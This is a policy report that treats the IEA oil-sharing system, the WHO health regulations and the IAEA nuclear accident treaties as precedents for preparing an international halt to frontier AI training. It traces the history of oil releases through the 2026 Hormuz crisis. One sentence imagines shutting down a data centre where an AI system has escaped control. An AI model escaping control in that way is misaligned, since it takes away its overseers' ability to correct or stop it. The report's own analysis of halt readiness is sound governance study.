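# Oil, health and nuclear emergency regimes as precedents for preparing to halt AI

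## What is a standby emergency regime, and why compare one with an AI halt?

A standby emergency regime (standby regime) is an international arrangement that governments set up in advance and whose main powers or duties apply only in an emergency. Between emergencies, its staff gather data, keep lists of experts and run drills. When oil supplies fail, a disease spreads or a reactor leaks, member governments have specific duties to one another, such as releasing oil stocks or warning neighbouring countries. Three of these regimes are old enough to have a track record: the emergency oil system of the International Energy Agency (IEA), the International Health Regulations (IHR) of the World Health Organization (WHO), and two treaties on nuclear accidents under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have started to study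 such arrangements because governments may one day want to jointly halt the training of the most capable AI models, and would then have little time to work out how.

### The working parts

A standby regime has seven parts. The first is a trigger, the condition that puts the emergency measures into effect once it is met or declared. The trigger can be a number. The IEA's Emergency Sharing System, the treaty mechanism for cutting demand and reallocating oil among members, applies after a loss of at least 7 per cent of supply. The trigger can also be a judgement, as when the WHO Director-General decides that an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm under the IHR. Either way, there has to be a rule for who decides. At the WHO, one official decides, with advice from outside experts. Under the nuclear treaties, the country where the accident happened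 has the duty to warn, so that country decides whether its own accident calls for a warning.

A decision achieves little unless the means to carry it out already exist. Some of these are physical resources, such as oil in tanks and caverns. A regime also needs contact points, which are one or more offices in each country that must answer at any hour, and people it can send, ideally from a standing roster (an up-to-date list of experts or teams). Exercises test whether the offices answer and the experts turn up. Each government also needs domestic legal power, the authority under its own law to make a company sell oil, hand over data or stop work. Without that power, it cannot order the measures it has promised other countries.

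The IEA requires several of these parts as conditions of membership. According to its *Membership* page, a candidate country must have oil reserves equal to 90 days of the previous year's net imports, and its government must have immediate access to them even if private firms own them. The country also needs a programme that could cut national consumption by up to 10 per cent, laws and an organisation to run the emergency measures at home, and the means to make every oil company under its jurisdiction report information on request. Finally, it must be able to contribute its share of a collective action, in which members agree, outside the Emergency Sharing System, to release emergency oil together and sometimes to take other measures.

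### Three regimes

Oil-importing industrial countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the 1973 Arab oil embargo, to protect one another against the next loss of supply. It has 32 members, all of which belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies. In February 2026 ministers invited Colombia to become the 33rd (IEA, 2026). In September 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the United States, the largest member, might consider leaving if it and the agency could not agree on climate issues, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026).

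The IHR are binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to the international spread of disease. Governments wrote the present version after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The rules have two conflicting aims, to control disease and to avoid unnecessary interference with traffic and trade. The WHO's *International Health Regulations* page lists 196 states parties, two more than the WHO has members. The amended text, in force since September 2025, applies to only 182 of them.

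The two nuclear treaties are the Notification Convention, on reporting accidents whose radioactive release could cross a border, and the Assistance Convention, on helping states that suffer an accident or other radiological emergency. Both followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, as the IAEA recounts. States adopted them that September, and the Notification Convention was in force by the end of October. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. An older list from the same agency has 128 parties to the Assistance Convention.

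In each case the crisis came first and the regime second. Advocates of preparing for an AI halt want to reverse that order.

### What an AI halt would stop

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers make one in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips in a data centre work for weeks or months on one enormous calculation. This sets the numbers (the "weights") that determine how the model behaves. In an AI halt, several governments act together to stop training on that scale.

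*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the fullest account of what a halt would require. It distinguishes three capacities that authorities might need: restricting training, restricting post-training (the further adjustment of an existing model) and restricting inference (the everyday running of a finished model). It treats computing power as the main point of control for all three, because governments can find, count, inspect and switch off chips.

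Training is the easiest of the three to police because it takes so many chips. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of only a few can then run it, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that a halt must come before developers have trained a dangerous system. Once a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as any further training, which requires more invasive measures. Deleting the model would not solve the problem. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, Barnett notes, and no one yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

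A halt is usually designed as a ceiling on the computation that any single training run may use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the infrastructure this requires as a "Compute Pause Button". In Barnett's version, states ban runs above the ceiling, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory, and let other states verify all of this. People could keep using existing models. If governments did not trust the monitoring, they could instead cut the power to the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but people would then lose the use of existing models too.

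A ceiling of this kind would not freeze AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better training data and algorithms would continue to improve models beneath it. This is a serious limitation, since Barnett collects estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Most detailed proposals therefore add limits on research, which would be much harder to check than a building full of chips. Finke also discusses how a halt would end, a problem that proposals tend to overlook. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed states the conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse because it had achieved its purpose.

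### Being ready to halt

Halt readiness means having the legal powers, information, people and procedures for an AI halt in place before anyone decides to order one. A country can be ready and never order a halt, much as it can keep an oil reserve and never use it. Barnett draws the same distinction, saying that tracking chips and reporting on AI capabilities "do not constitute a halt" but keep the choice open.

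Barnett and colleagues graded 35 technical measures that could help halt AI by how close each was to use in 2025. Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centres and defining a limit on training computation all received the top grade, which means they face no technological hurdle. Chips that report their own location or enforce rules from inside the hardware received the lowest grade, for measures with no working prototype. The grades are preliminary estimates by three people who want these tools built. Still, they suggest that a rough halt, with inspectors and power switches, is mainly a matter of law and organisation, while a precise one that spares harmless uses of the same chips requires further engineering. Most of the plans that Barnett and colleagues reviewed rely on some of the tools that aren't ready.

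They also describe a "Last-minute Wake-up" scenario, in which leaders do little until AI has caused substantial harm, then deal with the acute emergency, and only afterwards set up worldwide monitoring of chips. The acute phase might mean shutting down one data centre where a system has escaped control, which is a different operation from an AI halt and may need different powers. They conclude that without work beforehand a halt will be difficult "even if there is will to do so". They concede that these measures would greatly expand the authority of governments, acting internationally, over AI development.

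### Who wants to learn from emergency regimes

The argument for preparation is easy to accept but, on past form, preparation is easy to neglect. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention, through tests before release and limits on use, and barely cover how companies, cloud providers and governments would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha regards this as a predictable result of incentives. Everyone benefits from the ability to respond, but the burden falls on whoever has to slow down, narrow a product or fund idle capacity, so each party does better by waiting for someone else to take it on. Companies also benefit from vagueness, because publishing exactly what would make them stop leaves them less room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

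Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avert a disaster. When nobody knows where the danger point lies, contributions collapse, even though all the players would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha's remedy, drawn from other fields, is to make commitments in advance. The IHR oblige countries to escalate a warning within a set time, and the IAEA supplies a common scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so countries don't have to negotiate either one during an emergency. For AI, Mengesha proposes a registry where companies and public agencies would file "if-then" plans for given scenarios, so that each could see what the others intended to do.

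Mengesha acknowledges that AI harms are harder to delimit than outbreaks or reactor accidents and may unfold faster. The older regimes also developed over decades, which AI governance may not have, and nothing would force a company to follow the plan it had filed. Mengesha still argues that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later, citing the IHR, under which countries' actual capacities lag behind their commitments. The IHR example shows that a regime can survive its members' shortcomings, but also that members can sign up without being ready.

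A second argument is about timing. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on international AI rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. They conclude from earlier crises that an emergency speeds up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely creates new ones, so they want governments to draft agreements now and have them ready. Their model is an American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases, which was ready years before countries agreed to phase the gases down in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. They think a useful draft has its scope and main obligations settled, comes in modules that governments can match to the crisis that occurs, and relies on existing enforcement bodies. The paper also recommends domestic emergency powers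 that take effect under pre-defined conditions and are subject to judicial limits, along with back-channels between governments, rapid-response teams and exercises. These recommendations cover most of the working parts listed above.

This advice rests on thin historical evidence, mainly three cases that the researchers chose for their variety: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. COVID-19 shows that a mechanism agreed in advance is not enough, though it may be necessary. The International Health Regulations (IHR) were in place and the WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments then largely acted on their own. Chatham House attributes the failure to the WHO's existing weakness and lack of enforcement powers, and to disputes over the origin of the virus and over whom to believe. Neither Mengesha nor the Chatham House researchers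 argue for an AI halt in particular. They want the capacity to respond to many kinds of AI emergency, and a halt would be among the most drastic responses.

### Four tests

To learn from the older regimes, we have to decide what counts as success. Four tests cover most of it: whether the regime acted when its own criteria were met, how fast it acted, whether members kept their promises, and whether the outcome changed.

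Any count of how often a regime acted when it should have must include the occasions when the criteria were met and nothing happened, which leave fewer documents. Speed depends on the starting point, so a response that looks prompt when measured from the first official report can look slow when measured from the event itself. A country may keep its standing promises, such as holding stocks and staffing an office, but break those that fall due only in an emergency, or the reverse. A patient researcher can settle most of these questions from dates, stock figures and legal texts.

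Whether the outcome changed is a much harder question, because the answer depends on a world that nobody observed. Political scientists have tried to make the comparison explicit. Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, judge what states actually did against two yardsticks: what they would have done with no regime, and the best they could have achieved collectively. The score is the distance covered as a share of the distance available:

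effectiveness = (actual result − result without the regime) ÷ (best collective result − result without the regime)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supply shock would have raised the oil price by $40 a barrel, that a joint release of stocks held the rise to $30, and that the best possible response would have held it to $20. The release achieved $10 of a possible $20 reduction, so it scores 0.5. If the price would have risen by only $32 without the release, the score drops to $2 out of $12, or about 0.17, even though the observed price is the same. The score therefore depends heavily on the estimate of what would have happened without the release. *Disaggregating International Regimes*, Stokke's study of Barents Sea fisheries, tries to make that kind of estimate more manageable by splitting it into three smaller ones. The estimate is open to dispute even for oil, which has a daily price.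 Kilian and Zhou (2019) noted a widespread belief among policymakers that releases from the American reserve calm the market, and set out to build a statistical method for testing it.

Whether a reserve deters embargoes is even harder to judge. Resources' *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* lists discouraging an embargo among the purposes people ascribe to the American stockpile, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Strategic Stocks Weaken Threat of Oil Export Cuts* argued that large reserves had made export cuts less of a threat. That may be right, but a year without an embargo looks the same whether the stocks deterred the exporters or the exporters never planned one. Testimony published by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy recommends treating the reserve as insurance instead of using cost-benefit analysis to find its ideal size. That is sensible advice for a finance ministry, but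 it leaves open whether the reserve would work when needed. An AI halt would raise the same difficulty in an extreme form, since a halt that prevented a catastrophe would leave no catastrophe to point to. For a regime that has seldom or never acted, the remaining evidence is indirect: the state of its stocks, laws and contact lists, and its performance in drills.

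## Why has the oil-sharing trigger never been pulled?

The founders of the IEA regarded the Emergency Sharing System as their first line of defence against a serious loss of oil. By early 1995, when the IEA's history of its first two decades ends, members had been through two oil crises without activating it. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* page lists six joint responses since 1974, all of them collective actions rather than uses of the sharing system. In the early years, much of the reason was the high threshold for activating the system. Since the 1980s the main reason has been political. Governments would rather decide in each crisis to sell oil from reserves than be bound by a formula to ration their consumers and send their oil abroad.

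### The veto problem of 1973–74

When Arab exporters cut supplies in late 1973, the industrial countries could organise a joint response through the OECD, but only by a unanimous political decision. According to the IEA's history, opposition within the group ruled out any effective response. Oil companies therefore decided separately where to send their cargoes. They avoided coordinating because American antitrust law and European competition rules might treat that as collusion. Governments learned how much they depended on the companies, which had the figures on imports and stocks, the expertise to redirect tankers and control of much of the oil.

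The treaty that founded the IEA in November 1974, the Agreement on an International Energy Program, required members to hold reserves, prepare ways of cutting consumption and share the remaining oil by a fixed formula. It also gave oil companies an advisory role. Étienne Davignon, who chaired the negotiations, called the result "a sort of insurance policy". Disagreement among governments would no longer block action, because agency staff would decide whether a shortage was bad enough, and the emergency measures would then go ahead unless a large majority of governments voted to stop them.

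### How activation works

The Saeima's *Par Nolīgumu par Starptautisko enerģētikas programmu* (2024), the law by which Latvia's parliament approved the treaty, contains its current text in English. The general trigger applies when the members as a group lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil equal to at least 7 per cent of their normal consumption. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7 per cent. If the group's loss reaches 12 per cent, the compulsory cut rises to 10 per cent. The selective trigger covers a single country whose consumption would fall by more than 7 per cent. That country absorbs the first 7 per cent, and the other members make up the rest.

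"Normal" means average daily consumption over a recent four-quarter period. Each government chooses how to cut consumption, for example through speed limits, driving bans on alternate days, heating rules or fuel rationing. A country that holds more than its required reserves may use the surplus instead.

Activation has five steps:

1. The Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, consults oil companies and makes a "finding" under Article 19 of the treaty that a loss has reached the threshold or can reasonably be expected to.
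2. Within 48 hours a committee of senior officials from member governments meets to check the data. It has another 48 hours to report.
3. Within 48 hours of that report the Governing Board, which consists of ministers or their delegates, meets to review the finding.
4. The board then has 48 hours to cancel, limit or reschedule the measures. If it does nothing, the activation stands.
5. Members put the measures into effect within 15 days.

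These periods add up to 23 days. The IEA's history gives 24 days as the outer limit and says a real activation would probably go much faster. If every member agreed, the measures could start on the first day of a crisis.

Blocking a finding is deliberately hard. The table of votes that the Saeima published covers 30 countries. Each has three general votes, and most have extra votes for the oil they consume. The United States has 45 of the 190 combined votes and Japan has 17. Stopping the general trigger takes 60 per cent of the combined votes and 68 of the 90 general votes, so at least 23 countries must oppose it. Stopping the selective trigger takes 81 general votes, or 27 countries, so a country in trouble needs only three others on its side.

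All of this protection depends on the Secretariat making a finding. After a finding, activation goes ahead unless opponents win enough support to stop it. Any member may ask for a finding, but if the Secretariat hasn't made one within 72 hours, the country has to take its case to the committee and then to the board, where a majority must vote for activation.

Deciding whether the threshold has been reached also takes judgement, even though it is a fixed percentage. The Secretariat has to estimate how much oil members would have received without the disruption, how much the world has lost and how much of that loss will fall on members. Some of the figures come from company forecasts.

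### Who gives up oil and who receives it

Once the general trigger is in effect, the treaty gives each country a "supply right", the amount of oil it may keep or receive from production and imports:

supply right = permissible consumption − reserve drawdown obligation

Permissible consumption is normal consumption minus the compulsory cut. The drawdown obligation is the country's share of the gap that remains after everyone has made that cut:

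reserve drawdown obligation = group shortfall × (country's required reserves ÷ group's required reserves)

The group shortfall is members' total permissible consumption minus the oil still available from their own production and imports. A country with less oil than its supply right receives the difference, and a country with more gives up the excess.

Suppose the group has only two members, A and B, which each consume 10 million barrels a day (mb/d). A imports all its oil, while B imports half and produces the rest. Exporters impose an embargo that cuts A's supply by 2 mb/d. That is 10 per cent of the group's consumption, so the general trigger applies and both countries must cut consumption by 7 per cent. Together they may consume 18.6 mb/d but have only 18, which leaves a shortfall of 0.6. Required reserves depend on net imports, so A must hold twice as much as B and covers two-thirds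 of the shortfall.

| mb/d | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Permissible consumption | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Reserve drawdown obligation | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Supply right | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Oil available from production and imports | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Result | receives 0.9 | gives up 0.9 |

After the transfer and the reserve drawdown, both countries have 9.3 mb/d to use, so each has lost 7 per cent of its oil. Without the system, A would have lost a fifth of its oil and B none. The system was meant to share the loss so that an exporter would gain little by singling out one country.

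The treaty has no formal penalties, but the formula penalizes countries that fall short, because it calculates each country's supply right as if it had cut its consumption and held its required reserves. If A didn't cut its consumption, its supply right would still be 8.9 mb/d, and it would have to find the missing oil itself. A country doesn't have to draw on its reserves, but it gets no extra oil if it leaves them alone.

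Governments would rely on companies to move the oil. Each month, companies would offer to divert cargoes, industry experts in Paris would match the offers, and the agency's executive director would approve them. Governments would order companies to deliver only if the voluntary offers fell short. By the mid-1990s, about forty companies, which handled an estimated 70 per cent of internationally traded oil, were cooperating with the agency, according to the IEA's history.

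### Near misses, 1979 to 1991

Iran's oil exports almost stopped in December 1978, during the revolution. By March 1979 the Secretariat judged that the group's loss was below 7 per cent but some members' losses were above it. The Governing Board used neither trigger and instead agreed that members would together cut their demand by about 2 mb/d, or 5 per cent of their consumption.

This goal was not legally binding. Governments promised only their "firm political determination", and the board set no figures for individual countries. In its history the IEA concedes that these two weaknesses substantially impaired the decision, because no government had been assigned a share it could be held to. In May ministers found that the 2 mb/d shortfall remained. By October oil prices had doubled since January, and the board was still calling for more effort to reach the goal by the end of the year.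 Ministers finally set import targets for each country in December.

Sweden asked for the selective trigger in May 1979, when its shortfall exceeded 7 per cent. This was the only formal request any country had made by 1995. The board found too little support for activation and referred the case back to the Secretariat for further study and talks with oil companies, which had the same immediate effect as a formal refusal. The Secretariat attributed the shortage to a severe winter, reduced deliveries from the Soviet Union, price controls and technical problems. In June the executive director, Ulf Lantzke, found several large oil companies willing to consider helping, and the shortage soon eased.

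Of the near misses, Sweden's case comes closest to a failure by the regime's own criteria. The IEA's history is inconsistent about whether the formal conditions for activation were met. One passage accepts that they were, while another says only that the selective trigger "might have been reached". A year after Sweden's request, Lantzke wrote to member governments that the system was for shortages caused by embargoes, wars and major natural disasters, and not for strikes, ordinary market fluctuations or shortages that would probably end soon. Whether or not the board had Sweden in mind when it asked for this letter, the new guidance would have made a similar request easier to turn down.

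War between Iraq and Iran removed another 4 mb/d from the market in the autumn of 1980. The group's loss again stayed well below 7 per cent, but spot prices, the prices for immediate delivery, rose to around $40 a barrel. In December ministers agreed to draw on stocks, discourage companies from buying at very high prices and help countries that were running short. They said openly that one purpose was to keep members out of situations that would justify activating the selective trigger.

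In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and a United Nations embargo on both countries' oil removed 4.3 million barrels a day from the market. About two-thirds of that loss fell directly on IEA countries. OECD countries, a slightly larger group, were using about 38 million barrels a day, so the IEA members' initial loss was between 7 and 8 per cent of consumption. But the trigger depends on the loss that remains after other suppliers have replaced what they can. A week after the invasion, the board concluded that other producers and high stocks could cover the gap. According to the IEA's history, neither the group nor any single member reached the threshold.

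The crisis did lead the agency to activate part of the Emergency Sharing System, as it had in 1979. Companies and governments began sending the detailed monthly reports that the system needs, partly so that the agency could see whether the 7 per cent threshold was near. When fighting began in January 1991, members carried out a plan to release stocks and save oil. The plan gave each country its own figure, which the 1979 goal had not done.

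### From an automatic trigger to a political choice

The Iranian crisis convinced members that a loss well below 7 per cent could do severe economic damage, so in December 1981 the board adopted a separate procedure for smaller disruptions. It required the board to meet promptly and consider a list of measures, including stock releases, restrictions on consumption and switching to other fuels. None of these measures was compulsory.

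A July 1984 decision created the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures (CERM), which made stock releases the centre of the response. The board's chairman calls a meeting when the world has suffered, or is about to suffer, a significant net loss of oil. Governments then consult on how much stock to release, for how long and who will contribute. Every member must help to restore the balance of supply and demand, but it can choose between releasing stocks and other measures. CERM has no numerical threshold, and nothing happens by default. The IEA acknowledges in its history that CERM requires a political decision and so lacks the "fail-safe" feature of the treaty. It argues that the members' general commitment to act and the continued existence of the Emergency Sharing System for the worst cases partly make up for this.

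In February 1995 the board went further and extended CERM to disruptions of any size, including those above 7 per cent. Even when a loss reached the threshold for a finding, the board would normally wait for stock releases and demand restraint to take full effect, and turn to oil sharing only if they proved insufficient. The Secretariat would also give full consideration to planned releases and savings when it reported on whether the threshold had been reached, so a government decision to release stocks could be a reason not to make a finding. Under the treaty, governments have a few days to object after the finding, but the 1995 policy lets their political decision come first and influence it.

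The IEA's board did this without amending the treaty, describing the decision as a policy on how members would use their existing discretion. Members kept the oil-sharing trigger in law but agreed to try other measures first. Governments could do the same with the pre-defined emergency powers that Chatham House researchers recommend for AI.

### The Hormuz crisis of 2026

The conflict that began in the Middle East on 28 February 2026 almost closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels a day of crude oil and refined products. The IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) describes the resulting loss of supply as larger than that of 1973 or any since, so this was the strongest case yet for triggering the sharing system.

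The loss of oil was probably large enough to reach the 7 per cent threshold. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) shows that world supply fell by 12.8 mb/d between February and April, to 95.1 mb/d, a loss of about 12 per cent. The treaty's threshold applies to the members' supply, which may have fallen by less or more than the world's. But the agency's 1994 emergency manual says that when detailed company data are lacking, the Secretariat should assume that members lose oil in proportion to the world. On that assumption, the loss was well above 7 per cent and close to the 12 per cent level at which the compulsory cut rises to 10 per cent. Extra deliveries from other suppliers could have reduced the members' loss, as they did in 1990.

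It is unclear whether the Secretariat made a finding under Article 19. On 11 March all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels. The IEA (2026) announced this as a collective action and did not mention a finding, the threshold or oil sharing. The agency's standing description of its emergency system doesn't mention them either. In that description, the Secretariat makes an assessment, consultations last a couple of days, and members then agree on a release. The Secretariat may have calculated the loss and decided against a finding, or it may have made a finding that the board set aside.

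The IEA's public response relied on stock releases and voluntary savings. In March it offered governments, businesses and households ten ways to save oil. It expected demand in OECD countries to be 0.93 mb/d lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, a fall of about 2 per cent, while the treaty's higher trigger would have required 10 per cent. By August, more than 115 countries had adopted measures such as energy conservation and price support, Winston (2026) reported for S&P Global. In October the IEA moved to speed up the release of about 100 million barrels of emergency stocks, according to Schuler (2026), in *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*. In November, Euronews' *Iran conflict sparks historic energy security threat, IEA warns* (2026) reported that the agency considered the crisis the biggest threat to energy security in history.

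If there was no finding, the most likely reason is the 1995 policy of trying stock releases first, since governments had large reserves to release. The market also adjusted, with alternative routes, new suppliers and flexible refineries helping to fill the gap, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). The agency's executive director, Fatih Birol, also credited higher exports from the United States, Brazil, Venezuela and Kazakhstan, and a cut of nearly 50 per cent in China's crude imports. As a non-member, China had no obligation under the treaty, but its lower imports left more oil for other countries.

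### Which explanation fits best?

The high threshold explains most of the early cases in which the trigger wasn't pulled. The group's loss did not approach 7 per cent in 1979–81, and in 1990 other producers filled enough of the gap to keep the loss below the threshold. The founders had based the trigger on lost supply, but much of the damage in these crises came from higher prices, which a small loss and some panic buying were enough to cause. The threshold can't explain why the trigger wasn't pulled for Sweden, whose shortfall was large enough, and it probably can't explain why it wasn't pulled in 2026.

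The oil-sharing procedure is slow and cumbersome. Redirected oil would take weeks to arrive, each monthly cycle has up to ten steps, and companies that broke contracts to divert cargoes could face lawsuits. The agency set up an arbitration centre for such disputes in 1980, but the centre had received no cases by 1995. Delay is a reason to try other measures first, but it is a weaker reason never to use oil sharing. The Hormuz crisis lasted more than ten times as long as the 24 days that activation can take.

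Changes in the oil market made sharing both less urgent and less useful. According to the IEA's history, the number of spot transactions grew perhaps twentyfold between the agency's founding and the mid-1990s, and they came to make up most of the international oil trade. This made it easier for an importer that lost one supplier to buy from another. The agency's early sharing rules were meant to limit prices and profits, but members dropped those limits in 1983, partly because they doubted that companies would voluntarily deliver oil for less than it would fetch elsewhere. A country that receives oil under the system now pays a market price, so sharing improves its chance of getting oil but doesn't protect it from high prices.

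Members' preference for stock releases is the explanation that fits the most evidence. Their combined stocks grew from 109 days of net imports in 1975 to 182 in 1984, and governments controlled a growing share of them. A release adds oil to the market, while sharing only redistributes what is already there. A release is also easier to defend at home, because a minister can announce that the country is selling oil it saved for an emergency. Under the Emergency Sharing System, a minister whose country had lost no oil would have to order cuts of 7 or 10 per cent and then explain why the oil saved was going abroad. Members came to prefer releases through experience in 1979–81 and made that preference official policy in 1984 and 1995.

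Most of the evidence about motives comes from the agency's own history, which tends to present each change as an improvement, so it may understate how much governments disliked being bound.

Stock releases are also limited, because reserves run out. The treaty allows the board to order deeper cuts in consumption once members' drawdown obligations have used up half of their required reserves, but those rules are part of the same unused system. If a disruption outlasted the reserves, governments would have to start sharing oil for the first time when they had the least left.

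## What happened the six times countries released oil together?

IEA members have released emergency oil together in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022 and in 2026. After a sudden and obvious shock, they usually agreed on a release within two weeks, but they took about four months to agree on one over Libya in 2011. The oil then reached buyers over weeks or months, and buyers did not always want what governments offered. The effect on prices is much less clear. Prices fell on the day of some announcements and rose on the day of others, and the 2011 fall lasted less than two weeks, according to one study.

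| Collective action | Disruption | Oil lost | Time from disruption to decision | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, then the Gulf War | 4.3 mb/d | 162 days to agree a plan; activated on the day the air war began | 2.5 mb/d |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | About 1.5 mb/d | 4 days | 60 mb |
| 2011 | Uprising in Libya | 132 mb by late June | About 4 months | 60 mb |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Russian exports at risk | 5 days | About 63 mb |
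| April 2022 | The same | The same | 36 days | 120 mb |
| 2026 | Near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz | 12.8 mb/d by April | 11 days | 400 mb |

### 1991: a plan agreed before the war

The 1991 release is the only one that governments planned in detail before the event they feared. Members had not needed to use their stocks in 1990, but they worried that a war would interrupt the rest of the Gulf's exports. In September 1990 the Governing Board asked every government to make the necessary domestic decisions in advance, so that it could act at once. All had done so by December, according to the IEA's history. On 11 January 1991, four days before a United Nations deadline for Iraq to withdraw, the board adopted a plan to make 2.5 mb/d available within 15 days of activation.

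Of this, 2 mb/d would come from stocks, 0.4 mb/d from cuts in consumption, and the remaining 0.1 mb/d from fuel switching and spare production capacity. The United States promised 1.125 mb/d and Japan 0.35 mb/d, all of it from stocks. Spain and Sweden offered only to cut consumption, while Italy combined all three methods. Finland, France and Iceland, which did not then belong to the agency, also pledged amounts of their own.

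The board also authorised the executive director, Helga Steeg, to activate the plan after consulting governments, and agreed to meet within ten days of activation to make any changes. When the air campaign began on 17 January, Steeg consulted the participants by telephone and gave formal notice the same day. This is the closest the oil regime has come to what advocates of halt readiness want, because members had agreed on the measures and each country's share before they knew whether they would need them. They also had more than five months to prepare, and a public deadline.

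Buyers took much less oil than governments offered. The United States offered more than 4 million tonnes of crude (roughly 30 million barrels), and Germany's stockholding body offered 650,000 tonnes of refined products. Each sold only about half. Japan instead reduced the reserves that companies had to hold by four days' worth of imports, which freed 1.4 million tonnes. The board ended the plan on 6 March, less than a week after the fighting stopped.

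Oil prices fell by about a third on the first day of the air war, but the plan probably contributed little to the fall. The agency's group of government experts concluded that the allies' early military advantage had "a decisive effect on markets" and that the plan also had a calming effect. News of the plan and of the military advantage reached traders within hours of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the fall in prices how much the plan contributed. Steeg had also told the press that there was no physical shortage. Members were releasing oil as a precaution against a loss of supply that did not happen.

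### 2005 and 2022: quick decisions

Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf coast on 29 August 2005 and closed refineries as well as oil wells. On 2 September, member countries agreed to offer 60 million barrels. The damage was obvious and had hit the largest member, and no government had to judge a foreign producer's intentions.

Members moved almost as fast after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. They agreed on a first release on 1 March and on a second, nearly twice as large, a month later. The two releases totalled 182.7 mb, according to IENE's *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* (2026), which reproduces a Reuters report. Russia was still exporting most of its oil when members agreed on the first release, so they were again acting on an expected loss. This time Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose on the day of the announcement.

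### 2011: four months of argument over Libya

The uprising in Libya began in February 2011 and by late June had kept an estimated 132 million barrels of oil off the market. *Lessons Learned From the 2011 Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release* (Clayton 2012), a working paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives the fullest account of what followed. American officials began pressing for a release in March, but other members resisted at first. Formal talks were under way by late April. In May, President Obama telephoned the rulers of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait and raised the matter at a G8 summit. Members agreed only on 23 June, after the oil exporters' group OPEC had failed to raise its production quotas. Twelve countries would offer 60 million barrels, less than half of what the market had already lost.

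The delay came from a disagreement about what counts as an emergency. Refineries in southern Europe were running short of Libyan oil, which suits them because it is light and low in sulphur. Refiners elsewhere seemed well supplied, and several analysts suspected that governments were using Libya as a pretext to lower fuel prices and support a weak economic recovery. Clayton thinks the slow decision made this suspicion worse. It also left months for rumours to unsettle the market, and the release came after the spring, when oil reached about $125 a barrel.

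Brent fell by 6 per cent on the day of the announcement and by another 2 per cent the next day. By the first week of July it had recovered these losses and was $4 higher than on the day of the announcement. Economic news had improved, the American stock market had risen by more than 6 per cent, and the dollar had weakened against the euro. Clayton accepts that without this news the price might have stayed down for longer, but argues that this shows how quickly ordinary economic news can overwhelm a release of this size. A fall in world demand of just 0.5 mb/d lasting two years would total 365 mb, about six times the 2011 pledge.

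The evidence of an effect is better in the market for light, low-sulphur crude, the kind Libya had stopped exporting. The United States sold 30.6 million barrels of it to domestic refiners, who then imported less from West Africa, so European refiners could buy those cargoes instead. The price gap between low-sulphur Brent and high-sulphur Dubai crude had widened when Libyan exports stopped, and it largely closed in the second half of the year. The premium for immediate delivery almost disappeared when members announced the release, and came back once they had delivered the oil. These comparisons are more informative than the headline price, because news about the world economy tends to move both prices in each comparison. They still do not isolate the effect of the release, since Libya's production was recovering by the autumn and reached half its pre-war level by December.

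The release would probably have done more if members had designed it differently. About 22 million of the 60 million barrels took the form of lower stockholding requirements for companies in Europe and Japan, which allowed those companies to sell oil but did not oblige them to. European companies already held more refined products than the rules required, and poor refining margins gave them little reason to sell more. Goldman Sachs analysts expected this part of the release to have "an almost negligible impact on oil prices". The agency replied that lower requirements were no less effective than public sales because companies would draw on the extra oil when market conditions warranted it. Clayton accepts this in theory but not for Europe in the summer of 2011, and would have preferred governments to auction more light crude from their own stocks.

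### 2026: from "no plans" to 400 million barrels

On 6 March 2026, six days after the start of the war that nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the agency's head, Fatih Birol, said that members had no plans for collective action. He said there was "plenty of oil in the market" and that the problem was temporary and logistical, according to Argus Media's *IEA's Birol says no plans to release oil stocks yet* (2026). Within days oil passed $100 a barrel. The price then eased, which Axios' *International agency announces historic oil release amid Iran war* (2026) links to signals from President Trump.

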